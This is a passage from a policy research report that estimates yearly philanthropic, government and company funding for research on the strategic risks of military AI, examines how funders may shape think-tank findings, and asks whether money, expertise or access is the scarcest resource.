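| AI | 2 | $900,000 | 6% |
| Emerging technology in general | 5 | $2,385,000 | 17% |
| Neither | 24 | $10,609,000 | 76% |

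The two AI grants are $500,000 to the Arms Control Association, for safety recommendations on AI in nuclear operations, and $400,000 to the Institute for Security and Technology, for a programme that teaches nuclear and AI specialists about each other's fields. Only the first is mainly for research, so it is the clearest example of nuclear philanthropy's support for this field.

The five general grants cover "emerging and disruptive technologies", which usually include AI as well as cyber weapons, quantum sensors and better missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists and BASIC are studying whether such technologies endanger mobile launchers and submarines. The Rhode Island School of Design is studying how they affect decisions in a nuclear crisis, a subject in which AI may well dominate. RAND is examining whether they could strengthen deterrence without a large increase in warheads,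 and Princeton is assessing what the main ones can do. The fifth grant, to Perry World House, is the only one of the consortium's twelve whose title mentions emerging technologies, and none of the twelve titles mentions AI by name.

A few grants could be classified differently. Search for Common Ground received $450,000 for a simulation platform that uses several AI agents to model a crisis and test ways out of it. The project uses AI as a tool to study escalation in general, so the table lists the grant under "neither". Even if this grant and all five general grants counted as work on AI, the AI share would be only 27 per cent. The grant descriptions are also short and may leave out some work on AI. Harvard and Princeton each received a large January grant for broad research on nuclear policy, and some of their staff may spend part of that money on AI.

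Outer space received more than twice as much as AI. Five of the awards, two from October and three from the consortium, deal with nuclear weapons or conflict in orbit, and they total $2.07 million. That may reflect what applicants proposed as much as what the donors wanted, since the call for proposals that led to Carnegie's October grants named both subjects and the consortium's founders had said they would explore both. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* presented AI as one of the fund's main themes, so a donor who read the launch coverage could wrongly assume that the consortium's first round had taken care of military AI.

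Carnegie also pays for journalism on the subject. A two-year grant, described in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *The New York Times Company* (2025), funds opinion pieces on nuclear threats, including the link between AI and nuclear weapons. These pieces may reach more senators than a think-tank paper would, but they do not add to the research.

### Donors who came from AI

Other money comes from donors whose main concern is AI. The largest single grant is the $1.5 million that the Future of Life Institute gave the Federation of American Scientists in September 2024. The federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) describes an 18-month project of workshops, fellows and directed research, ending with a summit in Washington. The institute's *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)* (2025) confirms the amount.

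The whole grant is larger than the two AI awards in the nuclear records combined, but it also covers biology and cyber security, and only two of the project's five memos were on military uses of AI. If each memo received an equal share of the money, about $600,000 went to the strategic risks of military AI, or $400,000 a year. The 18-month grant ended in March 2026.

Founders Pledge made the strongest case for this field in 2022, but its grants to the field have been small. They include $100,000 for the Brookings talks and another $100,000, which a second fund matched, for CNAS's incidents agreement. Its 2025 grants went mostly to other subjects, so it would be a mistake to assume that this funding will continue.

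Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, could change the field's finances with one decision, but it has mostly funded other parts of AI policy. One grant that fits the subject exactly gave Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation $365,361 to study scenarios about AI and strategic stability. Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation* lists this grant without a date and marks the entry as having failed a source check, so the amount may be wrong. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* records a more typical grant of $443,732 over two years, made in April 2025 for research on international AI governance and the leading AI companies. That research might touch on military questions, but its stated purpose is civilian.

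Longview Philanthropy funds work on both nuclear weapons and AI. Its nuclear fund now gives particular attention to AI and supports research, unofficial dialogues and training. One of the fund's two managers, Matthew Gentzel, has worked at OpenAI and for the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, so Longview is better placed than most foundations to judge proposals on military AI. A second Longview fund, which covers advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, is closing. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* says that more than 2,000 people had given to this fund and that it had granted over $3.5 million since August 2022. Because it granted less than $1 million a year across all three areas, its closure will take little money from work on military AI.

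### A range for the yearly total

No funder appears to publish a funding total for work on the strategic risks of military AI. Adding these grants together gives an estimate, with a low and a high assumption wherever the records are unclear.

The first doubt is how much of the nuclear donors' grants to count towards one year. Half of each grant counts if the grants last two years and nothing similar follows until they end, but the full amount counts if the donors make a similar set of grants every year. The second doubt is how much of the five general technology grants goes to AI, which might be a quarter or three quarters. For the other donors, the low column shows what they would give if past grants have ended and nothing replaces them, and the high column shows what they would give if funding continues at the level of the best recent year. Stanford's grant has no stated length, so the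 high column spreads it over two years.

| Private money per year | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie's two AI grants | $0.45 million | $0.90 million |
| AI's part of the general technology grants | $0.30 million | $1.79 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $0 | $0.40 million |
| Founders Pledge and the fund it advised | $0 | $0.20 million |
| Coefficient Giving | $0 | $0.18 million |
| Subtotal | $0.75 million | $3.47 million |
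| Private money outside these records | $0 | $3.47 million |
| Total | $0.75 million | $6.94 million |

The table's figure for unrecorded money is a guess. Some donors are anonymous, some foundations outside the United States publish little in English, and institutes spend part of their general donations on this subject. Doubling the recorded sum to account for this money seems generous but not absurd.

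Private funding for work on the strategic risks of military AI is probably between $0.75 million and $7 million a year. The geometric mean, which suits a range this wide, is about $2.3 million. The largest uncertainty after the unrecorded money is what the five general grants pay for. Emailing the grant holders would settle most of that question.

Ruhl's argument looks reasonable on these numbers. The earlier comparison with pandemics assumed a military AI budget of $2 million and gave military AI a 41-fold advantage. With the other assumptions unchanged, the advantage is about 37-fold at a budget of $2.3 million, about 85-fold at the low end of the budget range and about 14-fold at the high end.

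The size of the workforce provides a check on the total. Assuming a full-time researcher costs $150,000 a year with overheads, the estimated 39 full-time equivalents outside government cost about $5.9 million. A budget of $2.3 million would pay for 15 of them, or fewer after workshops and travel. Either the head count is too high or somebody else pays for more than half the work. Universities pay their professors' salaries regardless of what they study, and several of the institutes also take money from governments and companies.

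### Compared with AI safety

Donors who worry about AI give far more to the safety of advanced civilian systems than to the risks of military AI. Longterm Wiki reports that the adviser Longview alone directed more than $50 million to reducing AI risk in 2025. The figure is secondhand and unaudited, and it may include some military work. If it is right, Longview directed about 22 times as much money to AI risk in a year as all private donors together gave to the strategic risks of military AI. The ratio ranges from 7 to 67, depending on the estimate of military AI funding.

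The full gap must be wider, since Longview is only one channel and Coefficient Giving also makes large AI grants. As a rough estimate of the total, AI safety's 1,100 full-time equivalents would cost $165 million a year at the same $150,000 each, or about 70 times the central estimate for military AI. This figure overstates the philanthropic part if the count includes company or government employees.

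The ratio in people was about 28 to one. The ratio in money is higher, perhaps because military AI work relies more on salaries from elsewhere, or perhaps only because of errors in the estimates, none of which is accurate to within a factor of two.

Longview's Frontier AI Fund paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months, according to the same compiler, about twice what the nuclear consortium awarded in its first round. Longview advises donors and has experts on both AI and nuclear risk, so it can move money between the two fairly easily. If its clients had put 5 per cent of their 2025 spending on AI risk into military AI, they would have more than doubled the field's funding, based on the central estimate.

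## Money from governments and companies, and whether funders shape the findings

Work on the strategic risks of military AI costs an estimated $5.9 million a year, of which private donors give an estimated $2.3 million. If both estimates are right, universities, governments and companies pay the other $3.6 million or so. Some of these funders also buy or sell the systems that the researchers study, so their money could affect the findings.

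### What governments spend

The US Department of Defense asked for $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in 2024, according to *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024), a critical study of the department's grant calls. Its request for 2026 listed about $13.4 billion for autonomy, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the autonomy category includes the drones and uncrewed ships themselves.

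Governments spend very little on outside research into how these systems might affect the risk of war. The table's figures for two American research programmes come from CNAS (2025) and Redden (2020).

| Spending | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI worldwide, 2023 | $9.2 billion | All armed forces (an estimate) |
| Pentagon request for AI, 2024 | $1.8 billion | Research, development and testing |
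| Office of Net Assessment, until 2025 | $20 million a year | Research on all strategic subjects |
| Minerva Research Initiative, 2020 | $11.4 million | University social science on all security subjects |
| Outside study of military AI's strategic risks | $3.6 million a year | All sources except private donors (an estimate) |

Even if governments supplied the whole $3.6 million, the Pentagon's 2024 request would be 500 times as large. Armed forces also pay for their own tests and for secret studies, so this ratio covers only public research.

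Other governments seldom publish what they spend on this subject. Britain's defence and foreign ministries commissioned RAND Europe's framework of strategic risks. The Netherlands and South Korea began the series of summits on responsible military AI, and the Dutch government also set up an international commission of experts. Most of that money pays for diplomacy. The European Defence Fund has about €1 billion a year for joint military research and development of every kind. A much smaller EU grant supports a network of non-proliferation think tanks that includes SIPRI.

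UNIDIR gets most of its money from voluntary government contributions, and SIPRI receives an annual grant from the Swedish state. Both institutes work on many other subjects, so their total budgets would overstate their spending on military AI. By the earlier head counts, SIPRI has 1.4 to 4.2 full-time equivalents on military AI and UNIDIR has 0.4 to 4.8. At $150,000 per full-time equivalent, the two institutes together spend between $270,000 and $1.35 million a year on it.

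In China the state pays for most research, often through its own institutes, but no public budget appears to show how much it spends on studying the risks of military AI.

### The American cuts of 2025

The Pentagon started the Minerva Research Initiative in 2008 to support social science on possible sources of conflict. Redden reports that in February 2020 the first Trump administration proposed to end the programme's main funding and stop 23 projects early. Minerva survived, but in March 2025 the Pentagon announced that it was "scrapping its social science research portfolio", in a statement that Free Government Information reproduces.

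Accounts differ on how much of Minerva is left. *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025) reports that the Pentagon "slashed" Minerva's funding, while Evans (2025), who lost three Pentagon projects, calls the program "shuttered in its entirety". The Pentagon's own wording supports Evans. One of his three projects was an Army-funded study of AI policy. Many of the other cancelled studies dealt with climate, migration and instability in Africa, so social science in general probably lost more than research on military AI risks did.

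The Office of Net Assessment was a Pentagon office that compared the long-term strengths of the United States and its rivals. CNAS credits its staff of about a dozen with foreseeing China's military challenge decades in advance. On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed, its staff reassigned and its contracts cancelled (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). Bertuca's *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (2025) reported the same day that the Pentagon's spokesman said the office would be rebuilt to match the department's priorities. But in August 2026 the Department of Defense's *Key Officials* (2026) still listed Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions", though a successor may exist under another name.

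RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from Singapore, warns that the office's closure weakens American analysis of Chinese strategy and makes miscalculation more likely. This is plausible because a state that understands its rival's thinking is less likely to misread its moves. But outsiders would have trouble telling whether the prediction had come true.

The third loss was at the US Institute of Peace, which Congress founded in 1984. The institute had published work on strategic stability between the United States and China. In March 2025 the administration removed most of its board and dismissed nearly all its staff. A federal judge ruled the takeover unlawful in May, and an appeals court suspended that ruling in June.

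Minerva and the Office of Net Assessment together had about $31 million a year, on the figures above. If 2 to 10 per cent of that paid for work on the strategic effects of AI, which is a guess, research on military AI lost between $0.6 million and $3.1 million a year. The higher figure is more than all private donors together give. The loss of published research is smaller, because much of what the Office of Net Assessment commissioned went to senior officials and never reached the public.

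### What AI companies give

AI companies could easily pay for the entire field. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, cites an estimate that private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024. The field's estimated cost of $5.9 million is about 0.006 per cent of that.

The paper calls for a "coordinated, large-scale effort" to understand how AI will affect relations between states, and says no coherent programme exists to support one. It names work under way at Stanford, CSET, RAND and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, and mentions a fellowship programme at Anthropic. OpenAI's own contribution is a conference series. The paper offers outside researchers neither grants nor access to unreleased models.

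Pruet and colleagues list the technical questions AI developers would need to answer for governments to plan sensibly, such as whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power would make scientific discoveries decisively faster. They also propose two new measures. National Inference Compute would measure how much output of a given quality a country's AI systems can sustain. Compute Mobilization Latency would measure how long a government needs to redirect that capacity to a national purpose in an emergency. Strategists could use these measures only if companies or governments released the data.

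Researchers can do some studies without a company's help. Payne's wargame, for example, used models that anyone can rent. But outsiders cannot rent unreleased models or versions that a company has adapted for an army, and the behaviour of those models matters most. The companies also supply the military. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A company that funded research on the dangers of military AI would therefore be paying for research on its own products.

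### How common interested money is

Many of the institutes in this field already take money from organisations with a stake in their findings. In *No such thing as a free donation*, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas of Sciences Po, a university in Paris, surveyed the funding of 45 leading foreign policy and defence think tanks. They started from a 2017 ranking and left out seven institutes that published too little about their donors. They counted a donor as having a vested interest in nuclear weapons if it was a company that helps make or maintain them, or a government whose security strategy relies on nuclear deterrence.

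According to the paper, all 45 think tanks had such donors, with 58 per cent taking money from the companies, 91 per cent from the governments and 56 per cent from both. Counting the overlap only once, that covers 93 per cent of the sample, so about three think tanks must have qualified in some other way, perhaps because they are part of a government.

The definition covers 39 governments, including every NATO member at the time, so the result is less striking than it sounds. A grant from Norway's foreign ministry counts the same as one from a missile manufacturer. The sums are more informative. CSIS received between $1.6 million and $3.6 million from 11 nuclear weapons contractors in 2018, and Brookings, which runs the talks with Chinese experts on military AI, received between $310,000 and $625,000 from four such contractors. RAND received more than $250 million from the US government.

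A donation does not by itself show that anyone's work changed. Suppose a company that makes early-warning software gives an institute $200,000. The institute might study how to make the software more accurate but never ask whether a rival would find it threatening. An analyst there might learn of a false alarm and decide not to mention it. Or the company might read a draft and have a finding altered. Funding could thus affect which questions researchers ask, what they leave out and what they conclude, and the evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

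### Which questions researchers ask

Funders openly influence which questions researchers study through their calls for proposals. Widder and colleagues read such calls to see what the Pentagon wanted from universities. They began with 46,175 documents from the US government's grants website, kept the 9,292 from the Department of Defense, and then kept the 7,187 of those that were PDFs, which dated from late 2007 to late 2023. They made the collection searchable, grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters to find recurring programmes, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. Then they chose documents to read closely. They describe the results as indicative and do not claim to have surveyed the whole collection.

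Their main finding is that the funding calls tie "basic research" to war quite directly. Basic research is supposed to seek knowledge without a particular use in mind, which is why researchers who dislike working on weapons often accept military money for it. But a 2024 fellowship for "blue sky" research also requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs, and a call to historically Black colleges suggests that research on laser sensing could help to aim artillery. Carnegie Mellon University gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the Pentagon, so its computer scientists have a strong reason to propose what such calls describe.

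The calls also follow a pattern that Widder and colleagues name "one small problem": the Pentagon praises a technique, admits that it does not yet work in realistic conditions, and offers money to fix that. In calls from 2017 and 2018, the Pentagon complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and in several it refused proposals that used it. By 2020 and 2021, it treated the spread of deep learning as inevitable, although it still listed serious faults.

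The Pentagon therefore funds only some of the research needed on strategic risk. A more reliable image classifier could prevent a false alarm, but a grant to build one will not pay anyone to study how a rival would react to it or whether a warning centre should use it at all. Minerva was the obvious programme for such questions, but its 2020 call stated as fact that, whether or not AI brings power, the world was in a race to develop it, a claim that a social scientist might have wanted to test.

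The study is limited as evidence because it covers only what the Pentagon asked for, not what it paid for or what the researchers then did. It does not compare the Pentagon's funding calls with those of a civilian funder, which may also favour useful results. University research also influences the calls, since new techniques appear in them soon after becoming popular in universities. The authors openly oppose American militarism, and one of them, Sireesh Gururaja, discloses that military money partly supports his other work. His case suggests that a military grant does not always prevent criticism of the military.

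A stronger example comes from nuclear research. In the 1980s, scientists disagreed about whether smoke from burning cities would cause a "nuclear winter". Egeland and Pelopidas cite archival work showing that NATO officials stalled funding for studies of the question and took it off their list of subjects worth sponsoring, to avoid drawing attention to it. The officials could do this without any scientist having to change a result.

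Companies also choose which questions their research addresses. OpenAI's paper describes the effect of AI on human perception and trust as central to the subject but leaves it out of scope, along with narrow systems for late-stage targeting. The excluded topics include automation bias, the tendency that led the duty officer in the invented crisis to believe her software. The paper concentrates on what more capable models and more computing power might do. OpenAI knows these subjects best, which is a legitimate reason to write about them, but it also sells access to such models and computing power. All 18 people thanked for interviews work or have worked for American institutions. Four are at nuclear weapons laboratories and one is OpenAI's own chief economist.

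Philanthropists deserve the same scrutiny. The best source on them is Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history of the donors and organisations that work on extreme risks from AI. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had granted that sector $330 million by 2023. Campos and Schiff write that the money let the funder express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through training programmes, fellowships, conferences and new organisations. They also observe that the sector long framed AI risk as a technical problem for researchers, which left less room for social and political questions.

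Something similar may have happened in research on military AI. CNAS appears to have shifted towards subjects such as chip smuggling, as one would expect if institutes study what funders will pay for. But its staff may simply think that these subjects have become more important, and one can't tell from a list of publications which explanation is right.

### What researchers leave out

Evidence of self-censorship has to come from the people who do it. In 2020 and 2021, Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former think-tank analysts and four people who had managed grants for funders. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. One answered "all the time" when asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it.

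The funders' accounts are more surprising because funders had less reason to complain. A sponsorship manager at a defence contractor had little interest in the research and hoped that recipients would hesitate to contradict the company's interests. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry said that the ministry's main means of pressure was the power to refuse future funding. A third funder, from the defence ministry of a nuclear-armed state, called funding potential critics "a good option" for a government that does not want a debate.

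Thirteen interviews cannot show how common self-censorship is. The authors found some interviewees through other interviewees, and a person who resents a former employer may be more willing to talk. They say the sample was meant to identify how funders exert influence, not to represent the profession. The interviews also concern nuclear policy, not AI. But the two fields share institutes and donors, and an analyst who avoids criticising deterrence would probably also avoid criticising software that supports it.

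There are no comparable interviews about philanthropic money. Campos and Schiff suspect that close friendships between donors and AI companies may limit the sector's ability to fund work the companies would find hostile. Part of the sector has since campaigned for a halt to advanced AI development, which no leading company can have welcomed, so any such limit cannot be very strict. A more likely danger for research on military AI is that applicants play down their doubts. A strategist who thinks AGI is decades away has little to gain by saying so in a proposal to a donor who expects it soon.

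The risk also exists with donors who oppose nuclear weapons. For example, an institute that depended on the MacArthur Foundation might have hesitated to publish an argument that the United States needs more warheads because AI makes submarines easier to find. Egeland and Pelopidas left such donors out of their survey on the grounds that they give very little by comparison.

### Whether money changes the conclusions

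Few cases of direct interference are known, but four of the nine analysts described one. The first resigned after a director cancelled a research project, reportedly under pressure from its main funder. The second had worked for a think tank that closed when a government under the American nuclear umbrella withdrew its money, and believed the think tank's criticism of deterrence was the reason. In the third case, a funder had several people disinvited from an event. The fourth analyst's managers had told them not to work on their own area of expertise because a large donor considered it controversial. Egeland and Pelopidas still judge direct censorship to be relatively rare, and none of these cases shows a funder rewriting a finding.

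Statistical evidence does not settle whether funders shape findings either. Freeman (2023), in *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, found a clear correlation between arms-industry funding and think tanks' recommendations on the war, but did not try to establish that one caused the other. In an earlier study of nuclear policy, described by Responsible Statecraft (2021), the researchers wrote that they did not know how millions in funding had influenced the think tanks' work. The Quincy Institute, which argues for a more restrained American foreign policy, published both pieces, so these critics would have had reason to make stronger claims.

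A correlation between funding and findings is weak evidence that money changes findings, because donors choose whom to fund. Suppose ten institutes favour a new weapon and ten oppose it, and its manufacturer gives money to eight of the first group and two of the second. Eight of the ten funded institutes then favour the weapon, against two of the ten without funding, even though no institute has changed what it writes. The funding can still make the public debate lopsided, since the eight can hire more staff and publish more than their opponents.

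Open Philanthropy paid about $55 million to set up CSET in 2019 and gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Late in 2023 the press reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to report on their most powerful models. Critics of these grants accused Open Philanthropy of buying influence over policy and drawing attention away from harms that AI was already causing.

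There is little serious doubt that RAND received the grants and played a part in the order, but neither fact shows that it would have given different advice without the money. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, previously CSET's founding director, had worked on catastrophic risks for years before the 2023 grants. That makes it more likely that the donor picked researchers who already shared its concerns. The $15 million in grants is also only about 6 per cent of what the US government paid RAND in 2018, so if the grants bought RAND's conclusions, its government income would be a much greater concern.

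The evidence is therefore strongest for funders' influence on the choice of questions, which is supported by documents. It is weaker for self-censorship, which is supported by a small set of frank interviews, and weakest for altered conclusions, which are supported by a few anecdotes and some correlations. This order may partly reflect what is easy to observe, because a funder who has a finding changed is unlikely to leave a public record of the request.

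### Four replies to the critics

Institutes usually respond to concerns about funders' influence by first saying that they disclose their donors. Sarma and colleagues state that RAND's centre began their study on its own initiative and paid for it with operating income and philanthropic gifts, and that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. RAND also publishes a list of the centre's donors, which is more than many institutes do. According to Responsible Statecraft, most think tanks that name their funders do not say which programme the money supported, and few give details for a particular report. SIPRI is an exception and publishes the source and size of every grant. In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas also call for more transparency, as a first step. Disclosure helps readers judge published reports, but it does not show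 which reports an institute decided not to write.

An institute can also take money from several funders, so that none can close it by leaving. A director who loses a donor by refusing its demands can cancel a conference to cover the loss if the donor supplied 10 per cent of the budget, but has to dismiss staff if it supplied half. Campos and Schiff argue that relying on a few rich donors exposes a whole movement to their personal misfortunes, as the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, showed. One analyst in the Paris study thought that having several donors increased intellectual freedom, while another said that analysts who had to please all of them watered down their arguments until nothing new was left. How easily a funder can withdraw may matter as much as the number of funders. One analyst with a single dominant funder felt fairly secure because it could not easily withdraw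 the money.

Peer review is a third safeguard, and works best against altered conclusions. A reviewer who sees the data can notice that a finding does not follow from it, but is unlikely to notice that an author left out an inconvenient case unless she already knows of it. Reviewers also don't see studies that were never done because they failed to get a grant. Academic research councils come closer to solving the problem of funders deciding what gets studied, because the government provides the money but other researchers choose the projects. In their survey, Egeland and Pelopidas did not count council grants as funding from interested parties.

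The last reply is that official money brings access, which no private donor can offer. Minerva's supporters told Redden that it built connections between social scientists and the military. An official who commissions a study can explain what her department needs to know, introduce the researcher to the people who run the system, and is likely to read the result. League and Dawson could write about escalation from inside a nuclear weapons laboratory. But the official who commissions a study may also decide what the researcher can publish.

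Pelopidas's programme at Sciences Po takes no money from organisations with a stake in nuclear weapons. This policy suits work on archives and the history of nuclear near-misses. It is harder to follow when studying warning software in use today, because only the software's owners can show it to a researcher.

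## Whether money, expertise or access is scarcest

Donors need to know whether money, expertise or access is scarcest, because extra funding produces research quickly only where a lack of money is holding the work up. Where expertise is short, the funding has to pay for training first. Where access is short, it may achieve very little, since a larger grant would not let a researcher see inside a warning centre. Funders complain less often about access than about a lack of money for projects that are ready to start and a lack of people who understand both AI and nuclear strategy.

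### Twelve grants for nearly 500 applications

If money were the main shortage, good proposals would go unfunded and qualified people would be looking for salaries. The best evidence comes from the first call for proposals of the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Carnegie Corporation of New York reports nearly 500 applications and twelve awards, a success rate of about 2.4 per cent. Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF joins Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) gives a figure of more than 500 applications, which barely changes the rate. According to Longview Philanthropy, the consortium awarded $5.4 million and received more than $68 million in "promising proposals". It therefore met about 8 per cent of those requests by value and left about $62.6 million unfunded.

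Even if the consortium had spent the full $10.2 million pledge reported in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025), it would have met only 15 per cent of the promising requests.

Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* claims more specifically that most promising projects need more money than one funder can provide. The awards only partly support this. The twelve awards averaged $453,000, about the same as the $459,000 average for the seven grants in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025), which Carnegie made alone. The claim fits small funders better, since one average award would have taken more than a quarter of what Founders Pledge's own fund granted in 2025. But that fund ended the year with more than four times the amount it had granted, so a lack of cash does not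 fully explain why so many promising proposals got nothing.

It is unclear how much of the unmet demand was for work on military AI. The consortium released an analysis of who applied and what they proposed, but neither its announcement of the awards nor Longview's summary gives the number of proposals about AI. A rough guess is possible from Carnegie's call, which listed five focus areas and named AI as one of four example technologies in one of them. If proposals were spread evenly across the areas and the four technologies, about 25 were about AI, or about 100 if every proposal in the technology area was.

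On that guess, AI accounted for 5 to 20 per cent of the applications. The same share of the unmet $62.6 million is $3.1 million to $12.5 million, or $1.6 million to $6.3 million a year for two-year projects. Private donors now give an estimated $2.3 million a year to work on the strategic risks of military AI, so covering even the low figure would increase their giving by about two thirds.

### How many of the unfunded proposals were good

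The call may have drawn many applications without drawing many good ones, because it was easy to apply. The first stage required only a form and a note of at most 1,000 words. Carnegie welcomed several submissions from the same person or institution, accepted individuals with no institution, and did not require experience in nuclear policy. The MacArthur Foundation had also recently left the field, which gave many organisations that had lost a funder a reason to apply.

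The readers also had only 19 days between the deadline and the date for telling applicants who would advance, although they could read early submissions as they arrived. At half an hour each, 500 notes would take one person 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. "Promising" is also the judgement of a fund that is looking for donors, and Longview's invitation to support the fund appears directly below the figure.

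Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of the 500 applications deserved money, and that people reading short notes recognise 80 per cent of good projects but mistake 20 per cent of weak ones for good. They would then mark 40 good projects and 90 weak ones as promising. If those 130 projects asked for $68 million in total, the average request was about $523,000, which is plausible given the limit of $750,000.

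In this example, fewer than a third of the promising proposals would be good, but those 40 would still cost about $21 million, nearly four times what the consortium awarded. The awards could have covered every good project only if good projects accounted for no more than about a twelfth of the money sought by promising proposals. Money was therefore probably short in the round as a whole, even if the $68 million overstates the shortage. This is less certain for AI, because the AI proposals may have been weaker than the rest.

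The terms of the next round suggest that the donors had received plenty of research ideas but too few with a believable way to influence decision-makers. In Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), the consortium says it does not usually favour meetings with no measurable effect on policy, academic publishing treated as sufficient impact, or training that gives people no influence over institutions. Applicants must name the people they hope to influence and say what those people will do differently. The consortium set no limit on submissions per institution but asked institutions to "be reasonable". Persbo and Seyle see a similar problem across arms control, where they think more investment is unlikely unless donors change what they expect research to achieve or have their concerns addressed. If they are right, money is short partly because donors doubt the results,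 and more applications will not remove that doubt.

A proposal on Manifund, a website where researchers raise money for projects, shows the shortage from an applicant's side. The applicant has contributed to tests of advanced AI models, including one of METR's benchmarks, and writes on nuclear verification with a scholar at Uppsala University. The applicant plans to study how crises could go wrong when states hand decisions to AI agents, which might escalate, fail to reach a bargain, or leave a state unable to keep a commitment. Five trainees would build an open testbed in which two agents negotiate during a crisis, because the measurements the project needs "cannot simply be looked up".

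The project costs $70,000 for a year. The applicant had secured $3,000 and had two larger applications pending elsewhere. A further $14,000 would pay for the first three months. This is a single case, and applicants for funding have an incentive to say that they need money. But it shows that at least one person with experience in both AI testing and nuclear policy is not expensive to hire. The applicant charges $4,000 a month for half-time work, equivalent to $96,000 for a full-time year.

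### People who understand both subjects

The view that expertise is scarcest appears most clearly in *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*, a Carnegie Corporation of New York grant record that includes the institute's new training programme. Carnegie writes that most nuclear experts in universities and civil society "lack the technical fluency" to assess how AI will affect deterrence, escalation and arms control. If that is right, we would expect nuclear organisations to be bringing in outside AI specialists, and donors who want to fund work on AI to have trouble finding good proposals.

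Carnegie cites no survey or test of what nuclear experts know, and it wrote the description to justify a grant. But there is some indirect evidence. In June 2021 Carnegie paid the same institute to bring security policymakers together with technologists from Silicon Valley, and more than four years later it still saw a gap between the two fields. Perhaps meetings teach people less than their organisers hope, or perhaps AI changed faster than nuclear experts could learn, given that ChatGPT was released after the 2021 grant.

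Nuclear organisations look for outside help. The Arms Control Association's grant for work on AI in nuclear operations names two partners, the European Leadership Network and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. The association probably lacked some of the skills it needed but found a group that had them, so the shortage of expertise is not absolute.

It is harder to tell whether donors struggle to find good AI proposals. None of the consortium's twelve winning proposals mentions AI in its title. If there were 25 AI proposals, each with the same 2.4 per cent chance as the others, there was about a 54 per cent chance that none would win, so the result would mean little. If there were 100, the chance was about 9 per cent, and one would suspect that the AI proposals were weak or that the donors preferred other subjects.

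Some AI researchers think their own kind of expertise is scarcest. Riley Simmons-Edler and four colleagues argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that rules for military AI fail when the people who write them do not know how the models behave. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, does not specify how large an update to a model must be before the military has to retest it. A lawyer could easily miss that omission, but someone who trains models would worry that a small update can change behaviour in a situation nobody tested.

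Their account of "brittleness", a sudden loss of performance in unfamiliar conditions, shows why testing is difficult. Engineers might train a targeting system on images of many landscapes, including tropical ones, but test and adjust it only in temperate parts of Europe. Those adjustments may make it perform worse in the tropics. An official who checked only whether the training data was varied would miss the problem.

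This is a good argument that technical knowledge is useful, but weaker evidence that a lack of it is what holds policy back. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that AI researchers are underrepresented in official discussions and that armed forces themselves worry about lacking AI expertise. They do not count how many researchers take part, or compare rules written with and without researchers' help. Most of the paper is also about AI-enabled weapons. They recommend keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, a rule that takes little technical knowledge to write. They also recommend banning or tightly limiting AI advice on nuclear strategy, and writing those limits would take a great deal of technical knowledge.

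Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, go further in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They argue that arms control has made the world safer before but that its tools do not work on AI, so AI researchers must take a leading role in developing new ones. Their best example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the outwardly identical SS-25. Experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement shows what an AI model will do in a crisis, and methods for interpreting a model's inner workings are not yet good enough for experts to agree on the results.

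Fujimoto and Benz base their case for the danger mainly on tests of commercial models in simulated crises, such as the one by Rivera and colleagues. They conclude that if armies deployed such models today, nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement. This conclusion is too strong, because two states could agree to keep the models out of certain jobs without predicting how they behave, although even this agreement would be hard to verify.

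They also leave open whether more AI researchers would lead to progress on arms control. They concede that persuading every advanced military power to open up its AI systems looks like an "insurmountable hurdle" at present. They compare military AI with the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal system of verification after decades of negotiation, though not for lack of biologists. Fujimoto and Benz blame the number of companies and governments involved, the spread of research skills, and the fact that most of the technology also has peaceful uses. All three obstacles exist for AI. But better technical tools could make access easier to negotiate. A government may be more willing to admit inspectors if, as with the neutron detector, they can use their instrument to answer one question and disturb little else.

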